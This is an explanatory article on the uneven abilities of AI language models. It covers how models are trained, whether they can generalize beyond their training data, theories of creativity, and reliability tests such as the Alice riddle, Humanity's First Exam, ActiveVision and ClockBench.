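# Jagged intelligence and creative leaps: whether AI systems can go beyond their training data, and what uneven ability does to reliability

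## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Jagged intelligence means that an AI system does very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find similar or easier. Researchers apply the term mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and especially to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This unevenness matters for originality, because critics doubt that a system trained on existing human work can go beyond it. It also matters for reliability, because people have trouble depending on a system when they can't tell where it will fail.

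Two publications from November 2026 show the high and low ends of AI systems' uneven ability. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. On November 24, a group at Google published a test made of questions that people find easy, described in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). In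 one example, models had to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simulated neurons. Each connection between neurons has an adjustable strength, called a weight. In the basic training step, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a well-trained network gives "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program, the optimizer, compares the output with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. Developers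 repeat this step over web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever other text they can get. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a program that continues text. Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding researcher at OpenAI, lists the later stages in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers pick the best of several answers, and further training favors similar ones. During 2025 developers added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Mathematics and programming suit this stage because a computer can check the answers. In a passage that hsu.cy (2025) reproduces, Karpathy connects this method to jaggedness, saying that abilities "spike"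 near the subjects where automatic checking works.

The optimizer runs only during training. After release, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every user. A model can still use what someone tells it in a conversation, or what it finds on the web, because that text becomes part of its input. The next conversation starts without that text unless the surrounding software has saved notes and supplies them again. Developers leave the weights alone because they can then test one version and serve it to everyone, and because further training can damage what a network learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

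The training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples a model learned from. A task is out-of-distribution when it is unlike those examples in content, form or the rule it needs. Suppose a small network has learned addition from typed sums of numbers with up to four digits. A sum of two nine-digit numbers is new in content. A photograph of a short sum on a blackboard is new in form. A made-up arithmetic in which every carried digit counts double needs a new rule.

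In statistics, a test is out-of-distribution if its questions come from a probability distribution Q that differs from the distribution P of the training examples. This exact definition settles little for a frontier model, because nobody can write P down and nearly any long sentence is new word for word, so P and Q always differ in some way. Researchers therefore have to argue, case by case, whether the difference should matter.

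### Where the term comes from

People noticed that machine ability is uneven before they called it jaggedness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the observation to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that machines need relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception. They also point to GPT-3, which handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

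"Jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on an experiment with management consultants. They meant that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on July 25, 2024. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and twenty minutes later Karpathy doubted that he had come up with the word by himself.

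The examples in Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence* are dated. Models ranked 9.11 above 9.9, counted two r's in "barrier", and could name thousands of species of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. In people, he wrote, abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Karpathy did not think the problem was fundamental. He attributed much of it to a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and does not know, and expected better methods in later training stages to help. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more pessimistic in late 2025. The Yale Review quotes him as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing".

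People disagree about how much of the 2024 picture still holds. Mollick tried Anthropic's newest model before its release and wrote, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That same month, Kelly and colleagues were finding simple errors in the best models. Both reports can be right if the errors have become rare. Someone who gives a model a few dozen jobs may never see a failure that occurs a few times in a hundred attempts, but a company that runs a million jobs will see it every day.

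### The human yardstick

An obvious objection is that "jagged" only means "unlike the human profile". A pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant and can do nothing else an accountant does, yet nobody finds calculators puzzling. Morris and colleagues accept the premise. They call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric", and they add that people are jagged too, since no one is equally good at everything. Their proposal is to build the human comparison into the measurement. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

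z = (x − μ) / σ

They cut off extreme values at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman skill cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z-scores over all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A model has J = 0 if it beats people by the same margin everywhere or trails them by the same margin everywhere. The worked example compares two Google models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

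| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On these numbers, the newer model is both stronger and smoother. Two tasks are far too few to support that as a general finding, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The human baselines also differ, because the mathematics scores come from an expert group and the puzzle scores do not. J is also limited as a measure of reliability because it compares average scores across tasks, so it cannot distinguish a model that always solves the same 80% of the questions from one that solves every question 80% of the time.

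The reply to the objection starts from how people decide what to trust. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, defines the jagged frontier in terms of tasks that seem about equally hard to us. People rely on the same sense of difficulty when they assign work. It serves well among humans because skill at one task predicts skill at similar ones, so nobody checks whether a mathematician can count mugs. The inference fails for AI systems, and Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a system's strongest abilities will overestimate its weakest ones.

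The Indian Express gives an example from the months after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, an error that the olympiad scores did not predict.

A single weakness can also hold up a whole job. *The Shape of AI*, from Mollick's One Useful Thing, describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies. This took two days instead of about twelve work-years by traditional methods. The system could not email the studies' researchers to ask for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases. The objection is right about the word, but people still have to predict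 where a system will fail, and their usual way of predicting does not work.

### Hassabis's diagnosis

Demis Hassabis has given the best-known account of what today's AI systems lack. He co-founded Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and recently stopped running the laboratory to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. The fullest record of his own words is an early 2026 interview in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), where he names three gaps.

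- **Consistency.** Systems solve olympiad problems and then "mess up on elementary math" when someone phrases a question slightly differently. A human mathematician would not.
- **Continual learning.** Systems do not go on acquiring lasting knowledge or skill once training has ended.
- **True creativity.** By this Hassabis means coming up with a meaningful conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, as opposed to solving a difficult problem that someone else has posed. He calls asking the right question the hardest part of science.

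His list varies by occasion. At a summit in New Delhi early in 2026 he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, according to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*. He raised creativity through a thought experiment about whether a model with no data after 1911 could arrive at general relativity. In April he spoke of continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports. He remains optimistic about artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away. By October 2026, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it within two to three.

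These are separate claims and need separate evidence. A calculator is consistent but has no originality. Hassabis emphasizes continual learning, and told CMSWire that for him learning is "synonymous with intelligence", but a system could make discoveries every week without retaining any of them in its weights.

On Hassabis's definition of creativity, the November proof does not fill the gap, because Riemann posed the question 167 years ago. But in Dublin in October 2026, after giving that definition, Hassabis said that people attack famous conjectures partly to develop new mathematics, which is sometimes worth more than the solution (Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*). So a proof can contain the kind of creative work he values even if someone else posed the question.

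### Three kinds of creativity

"Creative leap" needs a more precise definition before anyone can test for it. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990).

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something nobody had found within an accepted set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A good example is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was legal but lay outside the strategy that human players had developed. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, making previously impossible thoughts possible. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's postulate about parallel lines and obtained new geometries.

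Hassabis describes a similar ranking of creativity. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, he called AlphaGo's strategies a novel idea and added that there are "more levels of creativity than that". In the interview with Manyika, he asked whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go. In Boden's terms, a new strategy is exploratory, while inventing Go looks transformational. But a game designer might call inventing Go exploratory too, as one more step through the space of possible board games. The classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the space, which Boden's scheme does not specify.

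The Riemann proof raises the same difficulty. Every line obeys the rules of Lean, so the proof is exploration within the space of formal proofs. A proof checker cannot determine whether it also contains a concept that changes how mathematicians think. In November, its human author could not say with confidence either, because Alpöge did not yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

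The creative leap that critics say AI lacks is an idea that nobody could reach by applying or recombining known methods in a familiar way. This definition includes transformational creativity but excludes routine combination. Most of the argument is about how far exploration of known territory has to go before it can no longer fairly be called familiar.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A student who rediscovers a theorem without having seen it has still done something creative. For AI systems, showing that an idea is absent from the training data is different from showing that it is absent from the historical record, and much harder.

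### Showing that an idea is new

Developers of frontier models generally keep their training data secret, so an outsider who sees a correct answer cannot tell whether the model worked it out or was trained on the question. When training data includes test questions or close copies of them, researchers call it contamination. Searching the full data for exact matches would still miss translations, paraphrases and the same argument in different notation. Later training stages make contamination even harder to check, because they also use many problems that never appeared on the public web.

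Testing models on open problems partly rules out copying. If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, it could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no accepted proof exists. It could still have taken the methods from that data, and whether the proof was a creative leap depends on those methods. Researchers have four main ways to get closer to an answer.

**Altering known questions.** The tester changes a familiar problem in a way that should make no difference. In an example from researchers at Apple, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size is irrelevant, so the total is still 190. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added. This drop is evidence against consistency, but weaker evidence of memorization, since a reader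 may reasonably assume that a detail in a word problem is there for a purpose.

One way to test whether a model can go beyond its training data is to invent new tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, released ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, a set of hundreds of gamelike puzzles that come without instructions. The puzzles are new to models at first, but developers can later train on similar ones, and a model may solve even a puzzle with new rules by using strategies it learned in training. High scores therefore need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones.

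One way to test whether a model can go beyond its training data is to compare its performance on questions from before and after the date the data end. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its 2021 cutoff and much worse on later ones, which The Yale Review takes as a strong sign that the earlier problems were in its training data. A more ambitious test trains a model only on old texts, such as those from before 1911, and checks whether it can make discoveries that came later. Failure is hard to interpret, because far less text survives from that period than a modern model is trained on, so the model may simply be weak. Success is convincing only if no later text got into the training data.

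When researchers train a small model on data they chose themselves, they know exactly what it has never seen. If the network that learned four-digit addition can also add nine-digit numbers correctly, it has gone beyond its examples, because the researchers know those sums weren't in its training data. No other method gives as much control over both the training data and the test. However, a small network's failure at long sums may be weak evidence about a frontier model trained on a large share of the world's text.

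## Easy questions, repeated and slightly changed

The test with Oliver's kiwis added an irrelevant detail to a known question. Researchers can also change only the names, numbers, word order or layout of an easy question, which leaves it about as difficult for a person. They ask the model each version many times, because language models normally choose each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

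Asking a model the same question several times can show whether an error is an occasional slip, which can happen on any question, or a fixed gap, where the model fails that question every time. An ordinary benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, counts both as errors without distinguishing them. Asking again will usually correct only the slips.

### Alice's brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used this method on a family riddle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has all of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1. The researchers wrote four versions with small numbers:

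| Alice has | Her brother's sisters |
|---|---|
| 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

Each model answered each version at least 30 times under each of three instructions: to answer the question, to think carefully and check its work, and to write nothing except the answer.

Most models were right less than 20% of the time. Command R+ and Qwen1.5-72B were never right, despite high scores on standard benchmarks. The best averages were 65% for GPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3 Opus. For comparison, the researchers estimated that guessing a small number would be right about 10% of the time.

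The averages hide large differences between versions of the same question. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost never when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. With 60 tries per version, the standard error of a success rate p is √[p(1 − p)/60], or at most about 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a drop from near 100% to near zero. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also did very well on some versions and very badly on others, and telling the models to think carefully did not remove these differences.

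To check whether the models failed because they could not handle family relations or could not add, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed only the final question.

| Final question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | Low on average, with large swings |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Near 100% for most models |
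| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Near 100% for most models |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Near 100% for most models |

The question about the total number of girls is the most informative control because it has the same answer as the original riddle and requires the same addition. Models that solved it must have identified Alice as a girl and added her to her sisters, but they could not reliably identify those same girls as the brother's sisters.

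All four versions of the riddle assume that the children have the same parents, so that ambiguity can't explain why a model solves one version and fails another. But the versions differ in more than their numbers. Two list brothers first and two list sisters first, and some have a singular noun where others have a plural. The swings could therefore come from word order or grammar, though neither should affect someone who has understood the riddle.

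Average scores rose when the researchers added the sentence "Alice is female", which is redundant because the pronoun "she" already implies it. But scores still varied widely between versions. GPT-4o was now right nearly every time on two versions and did much worse on the other two.

For someone relying on the answers, the difficulty of catching the errors was as troublesome as their number. Wrong answers often came with a confident, plausible explanation, and models mostly failed to find the mistake when asked to look again. A common remedy is to ask a question several times and take the most frequent answer, but on the low-scoring versions that answer was wrong too.

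Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that the models generalize poorly, but not that they cannot reason at all, because most of the stronger models' correct answers came with correct reasoning. These stronger models had a working procedure for the riddle, but irrelevant details affected whether they used it, which is evidence against a full grasp of the rule. The models tested are now more than two years old. The researchers later found similar swings in o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, early models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but those are no longer frontier models either.

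### The car wash

In February 2026 a shorter question spread online: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 meters away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question closely resembles the one about a repair shop that Anuradha Weeraman put to several chatbots.

Opper, a company whose website puts one question to many models at once, published several sets of answers. In *I want to wash my car*, its poll of 50 models, 28 of the 44 recorded votes were for walking. In another poll, of 35 models, 22 votes were for walking and 12 for driving. The arguments for walking would have been sensible if the person had only wanted to get to the car wash. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, recommended walking because it is healthier, is better for the environment and saves having to find parking.

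Opper also asked models the question ten times each, and at least one of them answered "walk" all ten times. A user who asked that model again to be safe would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

GPT-5.4's results are less clear. It recommended driving in a six-model debate that Opper staged, and again when Opper gave the distance in yards. But hardprompts, a website that compares models on difficult questions, describes a GPT-5.4 answer about exercise and fuel savings that missed the point completely. The debate was an imperfect test because GPT-5.4 was responding to arguments for walking. A few single answers are too little evidence to tell whether the wording, the setting or chance made the difference.

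Stronger models from the first half of 2026 often answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer was to drive, according to hardprompts. The later GPT-5.5 gave the same answer in an Opper poll of two models, adding that walking would make sense for someone who only wanted to ask a question, pay in advance or pick up supplies.

A correct answer to the car-wash question is weaker evidence now than it was in February, because models may have since been trained on the question. A model trained on it might know that people drive to car washes and still advise someone returning a rented van to walk to a depot across the street. The short distance seems to lead models to suggest walking, and researchers have since tested this explanation in experiments. To find out whether a model has overcome the weakness, a tester needs to write new questions of the same kind, make several versions of each, and ask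 every version repeatedly.

### Two ways to score repeated answers

Researchers have two opposite measures for repeated attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is pass@k. The chance that all k attempts are correct is pass^k. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, but the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is only about 66%.

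The right measure depends on what happens to a wrong answer. In formal mathematics, a program such as Lean rejects every faulty proof, so a thousand failures use only computing time, and pass@k fairly describes what the system can achieve. An assistant that reads and pays invoices has no such filter, and every answer takes effect, so its owner needs to know pass^k. This is one reason the same models can prove famous theorems and still be hard to depend on.

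The chance of getting every answer right falls quickly as a series gets longer, even when accuracy on each answer is high. The table shows this chance for a series of 16 answers, assuming errors are independent.

| Accuracy per answer | All 16 correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19% |
| 96% | 52% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

So a model that is right 99% of the time would fail to complete the series about once in seven attempts. But real answers are not necessarily independent. If a model's errors all fall on a few questions, its chance of completing a series depends on whether those questions come up. Comparing a measured pass^k with the value in the table therefore helps show how the errors are distributed.

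### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, the Google test that includes the steaming coffee mugs, applies pass^k to easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started with posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and divided the skills the prompts required into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, identifying colors and simple arithmetic.

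In May and June 2026, the researchers wrote new seed questions for each ability. A question qualified only if at least one of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and it had to have "Shock Value", meaning that a failure looked absurd for a model with such strong abilities elsewhere. A total of 321 questions met these conditions.

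The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four and covers 20 of the abilities. Each family consists of a seed question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Of the prompts, 316 combine text with an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private so that developers cannot train on them.

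The 18 models answered every prompt six times. They could not search the web or run code, and they had no system prompt (the standing instructions that developers usually place before a conversation). To pass a family on the strict measure, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4, a model must answer all four prompts correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. On the lenient measure, family pass@4, one success is enough.

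Even on a single prompt, one wrong answer sharply lowers the strict measure, which estimates the chance that four answers are all correct. Six recorded answers can be grouped into 15 different sets of four. If one answer is wrong, only five of those sets are free of error, so the estimate falls from 1 to one third.

### What the models scored

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They passed 100% of the families on the lenient measure and an average of 85.8% on the strict one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%. According to Faisal, Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%, although it solved nearly every family at least once.

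These percentages are uncertain because there are only 136 families. To estimate how uncertain, the researchers redrew the set of families at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recorded how much the scores moved. They redrew whole families because the four prompts in each are related and don't count as separate pieces of evidence. By a rough calculation, the margin is plus or minus four or five points for Astra and about seven for Carbon. The gap between those two models is probably real, but a lead of two or three points would be only weak evidence that one model is better than another.

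If one success is enough for a whole family, a model can reach 100% on the lenient measure while getting one variant in every family wrong on every attempt. Kelly and colleagues treat the 100% as the ceiling of what a model can do, and they call the distance between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap. That gap can therefore contain random slips, questions that the model never solves, or both.

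### Slips or fixed gaps

The published scores can show which kind of error is more common. Faisal reports that Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. Two simple assumptions about the remaining 2.2% lead to very different predictions for the strict measure.

| Assumption about Astra's errors | Families with all 16 answers correct |
|---|---|
| Every answer has a separate 2.2% chance of being wrong | 0.978^16 ≈ 70% |
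| Astra always misses 2.2% of prompts and always solves the rest | 0.978^4 ≈ 91% |
| Measured score | 92.4% |

If the model always answers a given prompt correctly or always answers it incorrectly, asking it four times adds no risk, so the exponent falls from 16 to 4, the number of different prompts. Astra's measured score is far above what random slips would produce and very close to what fixed gaps would produce.

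Counting the wrong answers leads to the same conclusion. Astra answered each of 544 prompts six times, giving 3,264 answers, and got about 72 wrong. Missing the same twelve prompts all six times would produce 72 wrong answers. On the strict measure, Astra failed 7.6% of the families, or about ten. If the twelve missed prompts were spread over those ten families, Astra would have solved three of the four variants in most of them.

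These calculations use averages, and the real pattern is probably less clear-cut. A prompt that Astra misses half the time would also make it fail a whole family. Still, the result does not depend on one model. If errors were independent, single-try scores of 96% to 98% would yield strict scores between 52% and 72%, but the lowest strict score among the top five models was 80.5%.

Unlike random slips, fixed gaps remain when you ask again or take a majority vote, as with the riddle about Alice. They are easier to find in principle, since one attempt at the right question reveals them, but it is hard to know which question to try. A company might test a model on three versions of a task, see perfect results, and then use it on a fourth version that looks the same to the staff but that the model gets wrong.

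Fixed gaps in a model's ability also change how errors add up over long jobs. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy on each step would have a less than even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake. With fixed gaps, one job might run for months without a mistake while a nearly identical job fails every time, so an average failure rate describes neither job well.

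### Pictures and extra reasoning

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, which partly explains why visual errors are so common. But even if all the other errors came from text-only prompts, models would still be wrong about twice as often on prompts with images.

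The researchers also looked at reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. Extra effort raised scores far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones, probably because a model can fix an arithmetic error by writing out the steps and checking them, whereas a model that has misperceived a picture keeps reasoning from the wrong facts. Users can therefore get somewhat more reliable answers on text by paying for more computation, but this helps much less with images.

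The large share of visual errors limits what the test can show about going beyond the training data. GPT-4 failed to carry a rule over to a new case when it solved the riddle about Alice with one set of numbers and not with another. But a model that miscounts mugs may be able to count and just not see the mugs clearly. That mistake does as much harm to someone relying on the answer, though it is weaker evidence that the model has not understood the rule.

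### How much weight the scores can bear

The argument about fixed gaps assumes that the four variants are equally difficult. This was nearly certain for the Alice riddle, because only small details of one sentence changed. But a picture with a new layout can be harder to read than the original, for people as well as for models. A model may always miss one variant because two objects overlap in it, which would still be a weakness but would be easier to explain.

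Some of the wording is also ambiguous. The question about the mugs concerns those "in the forefront", and a reader has to decide where the forefront ends. Another published prompt shows a neon sign, and the model must give the color of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. Kelly and colleagues intended each question to test a single ability and class this one as color identification. Yet a model could fail it by misreading a word, miscounting letters, naming the wrong color or, if the grading is strict, using the wrong punctuation.

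When models are right about 98% of the time, mistakes in the answer key also matter. If the official answer were wrong for only five of the 544 prompts, even a perfect model could lose five families, or 3.7 points, roughly half of what Astra lost. These losses would look like a fixed gap, because the model would "miss" the same prompts on every attempt. One way to check is to test whether all the strong models fail on the same prompts with the same answer. Outsiders can inspect only the 112 public prompts for such errors.

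The choice of questions has a larger effect. At least one model had already answered each seed question incorrectly, so the test overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. The selection may also affect the ranking. Four of the five models used to choose questions came from Google and Anthropic, and only one came from OpenAI. Questions that older Gemini and Claude models got wrong may also be harder for their newer versions, which would give OpenAI's models an advantage. OpenAI holds the top two places for single-try accuracy. Its models may be better, but the selection is a reason for caution in comparing companies.

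The human comparison is weaker than the test's name suggests. Each seed question in the final set had four human raters, at least three of whom answered it correctly, and Faisal gives their average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%. Astra's 97.8% is higher, although it covers the variants as well as the seeds. The raters' figure also can't be converted directly into a human score on the strict measure. If people had that accuracy on every question and made errors independently, they would complete only 21% of the families, about as many as the weakest model. The true figure is probably higher, because some people are more careful than others and some questions are harder.

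So the results do not show that the best models make more mistakes than people on easy questions, and they may well make fewer. But the models' mistakes are still unusual in where they fall. A person who has counted the mugs correctly in three pictures will probably count them correctly in the fourth, and would usually correct a careless mistake on a second look. The top models tend to make the same errors when asked again. This pattern supports the argument for taking jaggedness seriously better than the raw error rate does, because that argument is about whether people can predict failures.

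Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" on these questions by frontier models over the previous six months. That fits Karpathy's expectation in 2024 that later training would remove much of the jaggedness. But part of any improvement over the models used to select the questions is automatic. A question could qualify because a model got it wrong once in four tries, and the same model, unchanged, might well do better on four new tries.

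Until December 15, 2026, Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes. If a new version of the test draws on these submissions, it will again consist of questions chosen because the latest models miss them, so a lower score on it would not mean that the models had become less reliable.

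## Simple visual tasks

When a model miscounts the steaming mugs in a picture, it may have failed to get the necessary facts from the image (a visual error), or it may have had the facts and drawn the wrong conclusion (a reasoning error). Visual errors made up most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, but a wrong count alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so researchers need some way to tell them apart.

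### How an image reaches a language model

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own list of numbers. To process an image as well, a common design uses software to cut it into small square patches and a separate network, called an image encoder, to turn the patches into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside the question. Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra vs Muse Glimmer 30B* describes the encoder in Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, a ViT-G/14 with about 1.8 billion weights. The 14 means that each patch is 14 pixels wide, so an image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels yields 80 × 80, or 6,400, patches.

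Some detail can be lost before the model reasons about an image. Many systems first shrink large images, which can erase thin lines and small print. The encoder then compresses each patch into a limited list of numbers. If two strands of rope cross inside a patch and the numbers do not record which strand goes where, later reasoning cannot recover that information.

A person unsure about the rope would look again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term active observation for forming a guess, then returning to the image to check it. Current models generally encode an image once and get no new visual information unless the surrounding software lets them crop or enlarge it. They can still shift their attention among the stored tokens as they reason. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as an open question whether models can observe actively, and built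 a test called ActiveVision to find out.

### ActiveVision

ActiveVision, from July 2026, has 17 kinds of task with five items each. For each item, a program draws a puzzle with a known answer, using random shapes and paths that are hard to describe in words. An image generator then turns the drawing into a photo-like image. For example, a maze becomes a garden of hedges, and a tangle of curves becomes a heap of rope.

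Anyone can try two of the tasks at home. For Traversal Point Ordering, you draw a long line that crosses itself many times, write S at one end, and put letters at random places along it. You then follow the line from S and list the letters in order, taking care not to switch strands at a crossing. For Tangled Loop Counting, you drop several closed loops of string in a heap and count them. It helps to follow one strand with a finger until it returns to where it started, and then pick a strand you have not yet followed.

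Three human participants solved 96.1% of the 85 items on average, taking about half a minute per item. Their high scores show that the image generator rarely made a puzzle unsolvable. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine items (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%). On the two tasks with lines and loops, the participants solved every item and no model solved any.

With only five items per task, a model with a true success rate of 30% would miss all five about one time in six, so a zero for one model on one task means little. But six models together failed all 30 attempts on each of these two tasks. On the whole test, the margin of error for GPT-5.5's score is roughly six or seven points either way, much smaller than its gap to the human average.

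Near misses do not explain the low scores, although the scoring was strict and one letter out of order made an answer wrong. On three path-following tasks, models usually went wrong within the first step or two. When counting, they tended to undercount, and by more as the true number rose. When comparing two panels, they missed most of the differences, and GPT-5.5 at several settings reported no differences on nearly every item.

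Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the images. It solved two of the 85 items, the same number it solved with the images when they turned its reasoning off. Increasing reasoning effort from none to the highest setting multiplied the cost by almost a hundred but raised the score to only 10.6%.

No ActiveVision scores seem to exist for the models released in autumn 2026. Results on other visual tests have improved greatly since July, so the figures above may not describe the newest models.

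### Reading clocks

Reading a clock with hands also depends on exact positions, though most people learn to do it as children. Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 and tested eleven models and five people on its 180 clock faces. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model must first decide whether the clock shows a possible time. For instance, the hour hand of a working clock cannot point exactly at 3 while the minute hand points at 6. If the time is possible, the model reports it. Other questions involve adding or subtracting time, turning a hand by a given angle, or converting New York time to another city's time.

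At launch, the best model was right 13.3% of the time, against 89.1% for people. By the time of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the best score had reached 50.1%. R&D World gives the human figure as 90.1%. On September 16, Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reported the newest available score, 66.7%. In a year, the gap between the best model and people shrank from about 76 points to about 23. No score seems to be available for models released later in the autumn.

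Extra reasoning did not help the earlier models. On an older ClockBench leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version trained to reason at length scored 14.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. Each pair differs in training as well as in the length of reasoning, so the comparison does not prove that longer reasoning lowered the scores. But too little reasoning is an unlikely explanation for the errors.

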